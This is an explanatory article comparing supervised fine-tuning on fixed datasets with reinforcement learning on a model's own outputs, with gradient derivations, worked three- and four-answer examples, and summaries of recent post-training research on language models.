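# Learning from feedback on a model's own outputs versus learning from fixed datasets

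## Two ways to train a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, such as texts or images, and can draw samples from it. Developers shape that distribution in two main ways. In likelihood training, they adjust the model to give a higher probability to the examples in an existing dataset. In learning from feedback, the model produces outputs, a person or another program judges them, and the developers adjust the model to produce more outputs like those judged good. Large language models, the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, are usually trained in both ways, and most research comparing the two is about these models.

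### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step, by what mathematicians call the chain rule:

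$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output consisting of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a post about a first date at the beach, and a person has written the two-token summary "beach date". If the model gives "beach" a probability of 1/2 as the first token and "date" a probability of 1/8 after "beach", the summary has probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. Such products shrink quickly as outputs get longer (forty tokens at 1/2 each come to about one in a trillion), so practitioners add logarithms instead. In base 2, the two tokens contribute −1 and −3, and their sum, −4, is the log-likelihood of the summary.

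Negating the log-likelihood and dividing by the number of tokens gives 2 bits per token. The average of this quantity over a large body of text is the cross-entropy, the usual loss in likelihood training. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Here it is 4, which means the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in an even choice among four tokens. Using natural logarithms changes the units of the cross-entropy but not the perplexity. Raising the likelihood of a text is equivalent to lowering the cross-entropy or perplexity on it. Researchers usually report perplexity on text that the model did not train on, so that a low value reflects good prediction and not just memorization.

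One more quantity comes up constantly, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the two generally changes the answer.

### One summarizer, two kinds of training

Suppose a developer wants a model that summarizes Reddit posts. The developer starts with a pretrained model. Pretraining is likelihood training on a very large body of existing text. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Reflection that was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text, about 13.7 trillion of them distinct. A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it may continue a Reddit post with a reply or more of the post instead of a summary.

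The developer could now pay people to write a summary for each of a thousand posts and then run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further likelihood training on chosen examples of good answers, called demonstrations. At each position in a human summary, the model receives the post and the human's tokens up to that point, and the update raises the probability of the human's next token. The model writes no summaries of its own during this training, and the thousand human summaries stay the same however much the model changes.

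Alternatively the developer could hand the model only the posts. For each post the model writes, say, eight summaries. A judge gives each one a number, the reward, and the update makes the better-scoring summaries more probable and the worse ones less so. The slightly altered model then writes summaries of the next post. This is reinforcement learning (RL): training that raises the expected reward of outputs the model itself samples. The field's word for the model in this role is the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing what to do. The text so far is the situation the policy faces, and the next token is its action. In symbols, training tries to maximize

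$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The subscript matters, since the average runs over what the policy writes and not over a dataset. Yang, in *Lecture 7*, of Stanford's course on natural language processing, gives an example with a news story about an earthquake. A summary that reports the quake and the minor damage gets a reward of 8.0, and one that chats about the Bay Area's weather and its proneness to disasters gets 1.2. If the policy writes the good one 30% of the time and the bad one the rest, its expected reward is about 3.2. Shift the good one to 60% and the figure rises to about 5.3. Nobody had to write a model summary for that to happen. On the other hand, an 8.0 contains no hint of what a 9.0 would look like.

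Human judges are slow and expensive, and RL needs a great many judgments. The common remedy is a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs, usually from human comparisons between pairs of them. RL against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. They began with SFT on a filtered set of about 123,000 posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it. They then collected summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original posters, and asked hired labelers to pick the better of two. They released about 65,000 of these comparisons as a dataset. They fitted a reward model to the labelers' choices and ran RL against its scores, with a KL-divergence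 penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against unit tests, but it can't check in this way whether a summary is good. RL that uses such checks as the reward is called RL with verifiable rewards.

### Three questions to ask of any method

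The developer who switches from the thousand summaries to the scoring scheme changes three things at once. The summaries come from the model instead of people, the training signal is a number instead of a text to copy, and the model generates new summaries as it changes during training. If the second summarizer is better, any of these changes could be the reason, and the labels "SFT" and "RL" don't show which.

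In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish training methods above all by who wrote the outputs the model learns from. They call learning on-policy when the current model wrote them and off-policy when they came from anywhere else: people, another model, or an older version of the same one. They emphasise this distinction because the source of the outputs determines which partial texts the model practises continuing. A model trained on human summaries practises continuing openings written by people, but in use it has to continue its own.

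Training signals also differ in whether they supply a target or a score. A target specifies what should come next at a given point, so a forty-token summary provides forty targets. A score evaluates what the model already wrote, often with one number for the whole text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. The score indicates that the attempt failed, but not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic.

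Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls the same two things the "state source" and the "signal source", and points out that researchers often use an algorithm's name to refer to both. In distillation, for example, a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on text that either model may have written. The student imitates the teacher if the teacher wrote the text, and gets corrections if the student wrote it.

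Training is online if it gathers new outputs and feedback as the model changes, and offline if it uses a file that was complete at the outset. This is easy to confuse with whether the model wrote the outputs. Suppose the summarizer writes ten thousand summaries on Monday, people score them on Tuesday, and training on that file takes the rest of the week. This training is offline even though the model wrote the summaries, and by Friday the scores apply to summaries it may no longer produce. Zhao and colleagues also separate online/offline from their on-policy/off-policy distinction, while noting that the two are related.

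Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates an answer and a teacher model scores each token in it.

| Method | Who wrote the outputs? | Target or score? | New outputs as the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people | Target: the next token | No |
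| SFT | People or another model, sometimes an earlier version of the same one | Target: the next token | No |
| DPO | Usually other models or an earlier version of the same one | Relative score: which of two answers is better | Not in the standard form |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Per token: a score, or the teacher's probabilities as a target | Yes |
| RLHF | The current model | Score from a reward model, usually one per output | Yes, though new human judgments come in batches or not at all |
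| RL with verifiable rewards | The current model | Score from an automatic check, usually one per output | Yes |

Several of these cells have exceptions. SFT can use a model's own outputs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 by sampling answers from a version that had already gone through RL, filtering them, and building a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. The training signal was still ordinary next-token prediction. DPO can also use newly sampled outputs. Lambert writes that the preference stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model, used about a million on-policy pairs.

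On-policy distillation can give the student a score or something closer to a target, depending on the version. Thinking Machines compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give each token the student wrote, and uses the gap as a penalty, which is a score. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, describes a version that compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the 32 tokens the teacher rates most likely at that point. This shows the student which tokens the teacher would probably have written instead, so it is much closer to a target.

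In RLHF, the model's outputs are renewed more often than the human judgments of them. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons of summaries to their labelers in large batches and retrained their models between batches. During an RL run, the policy continually produced new summaries, but the reward model that scored them had been trained on human judgments of older ones.

### The usual order of training in late 2026

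The standard recipe in 2022 was SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then fitting a reward model to human comparisons, then RL against that reward model. Lambert summarizes this recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT, and ChatGPT inherited it. The recipe has grown since then, but likelihood training still comes first. Lambert (2026) gives the current order as pretraining, then midtraining and SFT, then RL, in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*.

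Midtraining, a newer stage, is also likelihood training, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text than pretraining uses. It overlaps with SFT. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at NVIDIA for models that will work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. It uses hundreds of billions of tokens of code repositories, proposed code changes, commit histories and build logs, plus a small share of records of agents at work. One motive is that pretraining text contains almost no records of agents, while a very long SFT stage can leave a model harder to improve by RL afterwards. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that, for its model MAI-Thinking-1, pretraining and midtraining supply knowledge and predictive skill but "do not specify how the model should behave". RL is used to teach that model to reason and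 respond.

Many developers now add a merging step. They train several specialist copies of the model, each with its own SFT and RL in one domain, and then use on-policy distillation to combine them into a single student. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of task gives feedback on it. Micius-Flash has four teachers. According to Lambert, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has nine, and DeepSeek V4, also Chinese, has more than ten. Beam went through nearly the whole sequence: pretraining, two stages of midtraining, SFT, RL, and finally a merger of its safety and RL teachers. Its RL run took four weeks and generated over 100 million outputs, and it was longer and used more processors than pretraining.

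A practical reason to start with imitation is that RL can only reward behaviour the policy at least occasionally produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all score zero, and the model gets no signal about how to improve. Zhao and colleagues similarly write that useful behaviour may have to come within the model's reach before training on its own outputs can refine it. SFT is not strictly necessary for this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, though that model had already learned a great deal by imitation during pretraining.

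Beyond that, the order varies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small on-device model, lists on-policy distillation before RL. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) still has a DPO stage between SFT and RL, and finishes with on-policy distillation from several teachers. The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes the frontier pipeline as a loop. R1 went through SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again, with each stage producing material for the next.

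## The two update rules and the methods between them

SFT and RL can alternate within one pipeline because both build on the same basic step. Given an output $y$, the training software computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction of parameter change that raises the output's log-probability fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. SFT and RL differ in where the outputs come from and in the weight each output gets. The weight sets the size of the step, and a negative weight reverses its direction.

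### Deriving the two gradients

SFT maximizes the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations $y^*$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, so its gradient is just the average of their gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\,]$$

Every demonstration has a weight of 1.

RL takes one more step, because the distribution it averages over changes along with the parameters. Writing the expected reward as a sum over all possible outputs and differentiating gives

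$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

The first equality holds because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The result is an average over the model's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it by sampling a few outputs and scoring them. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a unit test or a person's verdict. This average is called the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, from 1992.

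Implementations usually subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, and use $r - b$ as the weight. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is zero, and so is $b$ times that average. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* reduces policy-gradient algorithms to one form, a weight times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The usual weight is the advantage, which measures how good an output is relative to the average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reasoning tasks, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

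### A question with three possible answers

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answers A, B and C. It computes these from three raw scores, called logits, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose also that training can change each logit directly. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is then 1 minus that answer's probability. The derivative with respect to either of the other logits is the negative of the probability of the answer that logit belongs to.

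| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only B is right: SFT on B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Only B is right: RL | −0.14 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| B and C are right: SFT on C | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| B and C are right: RL | −0.21 | +0.14 | +0.07 |

If only B is right and the dataset contains B, SFT and RL push in the same direction. The expected RL step is a fifth as long, because the model writes B only 20% of the time and its other answers earn nothing. (This is one reason RL learns slowly when success is rare.)

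Now suppose B and C are both right, but the dataset contains only C. SFT still pushes B's logit down by 0.2, because its gradient doesn't depend on whether B is right. RL pushes both logits up. Its push on each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between that answer's reward and the current average reward, which is 0.3 here. B's logit therefore rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14, and C's by half as much.

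A dataset with one demonstration of each right answer would fix this problem, giving an average SFT step of (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4). Building such a dataset is easy when there are only three possible answers, but nobody can write down every good forty-token summary.

The RL rows are averages, and updates from single samples are noisier. When only B is right and the baseline is the average reward, 0.2, sampling B changes the logits by (−0.56, 0.64, −0.08). Sampling A changes them by (−0.06, 0.04, 0.02), which lowers A but raises both B and C, even though C is also wrong. Only further samples can correct the increase in C.

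### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically a frozen copy of the policy from before RL:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

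where $Z(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. (DPO, the method that trains directly on pairs of answers, starts from this formula.)

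When B and C are correct and β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before normalization. The optimal probabilities are roughly 0.24 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.25 for C. A smaller β lowers A's probability further, but B stays twice as likely as C, as in the reference model.

Without the penalty, any mixture of B and C earns full reward, and which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. Each RL step reinforces the more likely of the two more strongly. If the steps are very small, B is already about 14 times as likely as C by the time 99% of the answers are correct.

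The more common argument for the penalty is that a learned reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* that this argument does not apply when a program checks the answers, and they drop the penalty.

### SFT on the model's own successes

A developer can combine sampling and judging with ordinary SFT. *STaR* (2022) does this for problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, the software discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then attempts the problems again. Researchers call this kind of loop expert iteration.

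In policy-gradient terms, the filter is a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. STaR departs from the exact gradient by taking the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, and by making many updates on each batch of attempts.

In the three-answer example with B and C right, two-thirds of the model's successes are B and one-third are C. SFT on these successes moves the logits by (−0.7, 0.47, 0.23), which is the RL step divided by the success rate, 0.3. The same relation holds in general. *ANCORA* (2026) explains that averaging over the successes instead of over all attempts gives the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, if there is at least one success.

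*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this logarithm as the thing to maximize, since it is the log-likelihood of a correct answer. If $q$ is the success rate and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log q = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

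and ordinary RL keeps only the first term. Dividing by $q$ also gives more weight to prompts on which success is rare, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. So the fivefold difference in step length in the first example doesn't depend on having a demonstration. A developer can get the longer step from the model's own answers, once one of them is right.

Filtering has a weakness when an output can succeed by luck. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives the example of two levers, where the left succeeds half the time and the right always does. If the original data contain equal numbers of pulls on each, a third of the successes are left pulls, and a model that copies the successes will pull left a third of the time. RL would continue until the model always pulled right. Repeated sampling and filtering also moves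 the model toward that result, since each round halves the odds of a left pull, from 1:2 to 1:4 to 1:8.

Qin and Springenberg also show that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective. They first write the expected reward as an average over the data, with each output weighted by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced the data. They then apply the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to that ratio:

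$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r\,] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\,r \log \pi_\theta(y)\,] + \text{constant}$$

The bound is exact at the start, when the two models are the same, and loosens as they diverge. In the three-answer example, the success rate and the bound both begin at 30%. Once SFT has fitted the filtered answers completely, the success rate is 100% but the bound is only 66%. To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg give more weight to examples that the improving model assigns higher probability to. This makes the updates noisier, so they cap the weights. Their version did better than ordinary SFT on the same data and scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

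The loop can also run much faster, with new samples at every update. Zhao, Chen and colleagues arrived at this version by simplifying GRPO. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of models that already reasoned well, so they gave a reward of 1 to any correct answer within a length limit and 0 to everything else. They removed the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation, and finally the baseline. This left the SFT gradient on the model's own correct, short answers, and they named the method on-policy SFT.

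On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it cut the average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. L1, the RL method that came closest in accuracy per token, reached 57.8% with 2,268 tokens.

Their most informative experiment varied how often the training data were renewed. They compared a version that sampled new outputs at every step with one that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on batches covering 50 steps' worth of questions, renewing the batch seven times. Renewing the data less often shortened the answers only modestly and lost a lot of accuracy. Both versions trained the model on its own outputs, with the same sampling method, filter and loss, so the likely cause is stale samples. However, this was one model on one benchmark, and the task was to choose among kinds of reasoning the model could already produce.

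Slower loops remain in use. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer by running several rounds of SFT on attempts that passed a check. To keep the model from drifting, each round starts again from the same base model and trains on all the successful attempts so far. When progress levels off, the developers switch to online RL.

### Reading ordinary SFT as RL

SFT on other people's answers can also look like RL on paper. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite its gradient as an average over the model's own outputs:

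$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. On this reading, SFT is RL where the reward for the demonstration is 1 divided by the model's probability of writing it, and the reward for any other output is 0. In the example, SFT on B corresponds to a reward of 5, and SFT on C to a reward of 10. A demonstration that the model would write once in a million attempts corresponds to a reward of a million. SFT does not actually sample outputs from the model, and Wu and colleagues describe the rewriting as only a theoretical lens.

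They argue that dividing by the probability makes SFT generalize worse than RL, because it concentrates training on the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Their fix, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, which cancels the division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT.

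These gains did not carry over reliably to other subjects. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. The model's average accuracy was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT.

Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's failure to drift, where examples with high probability get more weight, raising their probability further, and training narrows to a shrinking part of the dataset. When they kept DFT's weights but added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, they reached 42.0%. This suggests that the failure isn't simply due to DFT ignoring tokens the model finds unlikely, which include facts it has yet to learn. Adding the penalty to plain SFT didn't help, giving 31.0%.

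Interpreting SFT as RL doesn't settle which examples should count for more, either, and has led to two nearly opposite corrections. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient, but identifies the lack of a baseline as the flaw. It subtracts the model's current chance of success on the question, so a demonstration counts for less when the model can already answer the question. DFT instead reduces the weight of tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

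In distillation, the developer can also compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights each token in a fixed set of teacher answers by the student's probability divided by the sum of the student's and the teacher's. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 58.0% with plain SFT to 62.6%. An online method that kept sampling from the student reached 62.8%. On easier school problems, the weighting made almost no difference. The untrained student scored 60.2% on MATH500 when prompted with the researchers' reasoning instructions, which means that much of the gain from weighting only recovers accuracy lost to plain SFT.

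### RL on samples from an older policy

SFT can borrow features of RL, but RL in practice also departs from its own formula by training on outputs from older versions of the model. The policy gradient is an average over the current model's outputs. Generating long answers takes much longer than updating the parameters, so most large implementations collect a full batch of answers from one version of the policy and update on it repeatedly, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). After the first update, the rest of the batch comes from an older model than the one being trained.

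In asynchronous systems, some processors generate answers continuously while others update the model, and neither group waits for the other. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that developers are increasingly adopting this arrangement, and *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) calls large-scale RL for reasoning "inherently off-policy". Systems such as the one in *DORA* (2026) limit how many versions an answer may lag behind the model in training. A single long answer can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

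The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's weight by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This gives the right gradient on average, but the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 1.01 times the probability it had under the policy that generated it, the ratio is about 21,000, and that one answer can dominate the batch. GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), therefore use a separate ratio for each token and stop pushing the token's probability further once its ratio has moved too far from 1.

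Small lags seem to do limited harm. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that raising the permitted lag slows early learning. In *GAC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks when trained on fresh samples. With samples 16 updates old, existing methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower, while the paper's correction reached 53.7%. With samples 32 updates old, GRPO without that correction collapsed.

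Failures cause more trouble than successes when samples are old. Suppose a fixed file contains the wrong answer A with a reward of −1. In on-policy training, the model writes A less and less often, so it is penalised for A less and less often. In training on the file, A keeps appearing, and the objective keeps improving as A's log-probability falls towards minus infinity. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that this eventually wrecks the model.

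They also show that the baseline, which is harmless on fresh samples, changes the result when the data comes from a different distribution. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the distribution that produced the data, and a negative one pulls it closer. They keep the full SFT update for successes but multiply the update for each failure by the importance ratio, capped at 1, so the push away from a failure weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

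In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, RL on a fixed dataset. They used 8,321 human-written submissions to 609 programming problems, with rewards from +1 for passing all the tests to −1 for failing to compile. They hoped that human code would be close enough to what a pretrained model writes for the policy gradient to work. At first, the score of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple Python problems rose by 48%, and each pass through the data took under four minutes on a single processor. But at the best learning rate, the score peaked after four passes and fell to zero by the seventh.

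Other recent methods leave out the importance ratio and train the model towards the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with the older policy as the reference. Sakhi and colleagues find that, with a suitable baseline, the actual target of these methods is more cautious than the exponential formula for that optimum. For answers with very high rewards, the target probability grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so a few lucky samples can't dominate training. The wrong baseline makes the target more aggressive than the formula and training less stable.

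### What is left of the contrast

| Method | Source of the outputs | Weight on each gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | 1 |
| DFT | A fixed dataset | The model's probability for the token |
| STaR | The model from the previous round | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| On-policy SFT | The current model, or very nearly | 1 if right and short enough, otherwise 0 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | The current model | Reward minus baseline |
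| GRPO | A recent version of the model | Reward relative to the group, with a clipped ratio for staleness |
| Tapered off-policy REINFORCE | Any model with known probabilities | Reward, with a capped ratio for failures |

Despite its name, on-policy SFT is nearly the same as REINFORCE. Anand and colleagues' method is called offline RL, but it uses fixed human-written data, as SFT does. It also has a failure mode that SFT lacks.

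The remaining difference is the information available to training. Reweighting can change the emphasis among the outputs in a file, but it can't provide feedback on outputs missing from it. When B and C are both right and the file contains only C, weighting the whole answer as DFT does moves the logits by (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09). This step is a tenth the size of the SFT step, but it still lowers B's logit. RL raised B's logit in the earlier example because a person or program could check B and mark it correct. If the checker accepted only C, the expected RL step would also be (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09), even with freshly drawn samples.

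## What likelihood training rewards and what it overlooks

Likelihood training uses only the outputs in its dataset, so it can discourage a bad output only indirectly. Because probabilities add up to 1, any probability the model gives to nonsense is unavailable for the demonstrations, but this discourages nonsense less than one might expect.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let $p$ be the distribution that the data come from and $q$ the model's distribution. The cross-entropy, which likelihood training lowers, splits into two parts:

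$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log q(y)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(p)$, the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the data are. Training can't change it, so maximizing likelihood means minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, the forward KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$.

The forward KL averages over the data, so it becomes large when the model assigns too little probability to something in the data, and infinite when the model assigns it zero probability. The reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it becomes large when the model often produces outputs that are rare in the data.

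Suppose a question has four possible answers, two good and two bad, and the data consist almost entirely of the good ones. Neither of these two models fits the data exactly:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Bad 1 | Bad 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| Spread model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Narrow model | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

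(The divergences are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Half of the spread model's answers are bad, against 2% of the narrow model's, but the spread model has a much lower forward KL. The narrow model's is high because it gives the second good answer a probability of only 0.01, which alone contributes 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01), or 1.91 nats. The spread model's two bad answers together contribute −0.06 nats. They hurt its score only by taking probability from the good answers, which have 0.25 each instead of 0.49. In the reverse KL, the same two bad answers contribute 1.61 nats, while the good answer that the narrow model rarely gives adds nothing.

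Lambert calls these tendencies by their standard names, "mode covering" for the forward KL and "mode seeking" for the reverse KL. A mode is a region of high probability. Which KL a developer should choose depends on the use. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (*A note on the evaluation of generative models*, 2015) point out that a program for compressing images must assign some probability to every plausible image, while a program for repairing a damaged image may need only one plausible result. A summarizer is closer to the repair program, since the user reads one summary.

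### When a model cannot match its data

If the four-answer model could learn any set of probabilities, training on either divergence would end at 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, where both are zero. (It would also go on giving bad answers 2% of the time, because the data do.)

Theis and colleagues show the difference by fitting a single bell curve to data with more than one cluster. Maximum likelihood stretches the curve over all the clusters and the empty space between them. With two other training objectives, the curve fits one cluster and misses the rest. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) reports a similar comparison of the forward and reverse KL. A bell curve showed the textbook behaviour, in which the forward KL covers all the clusters and the reverse KL picks one, but a flexible model recovered all the clusters with either.

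The direction can matter even for language models, which are extremely flexible, because training can fail to find a solution that the model could represent. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) built a small example of this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on random walks through a star-shaped graph. At the centre of the star, the walks in the training data took the arm leading to the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The networks had enough capacity to learn to pick the right arm from a list of connections, but this is hard to learn by predicting the next token.

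Pipis and colleagues also prove that if a learner can't tell the arms apart, maximum likelihood divides the 0.7 probability of progress equally among them. With five arms, each gets 0.14, while going back keeps its 0.3. A model that samples from these probabilities takes a wrong arm 56% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action instead, it keeps going back to the start, even though the data favoured progress by more than two to one.

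Using the reverse KL instead would not help, because the learner would still have no way to tell the arms apart. The reverse KL is infinite for any learner that sometimes takes an arm absent from the data, so this learner could do no better than to go back every time, which gives a reverse KL of 1.2 nats.

### Good likelihood with bad samples

The spread model in the four-answer example is crude, but Theis and colleagues make the same point about models that are very good by the usual measure. If we replace 99% of an excellent image model's samples with white noise, the new model still gives every real image at least a hundredth of its former probability, so its log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 0.0045 nats per pixel. The gap between two competing models can be thousands of nats per image, so the noisy model would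 keep its place on a leaderboard.

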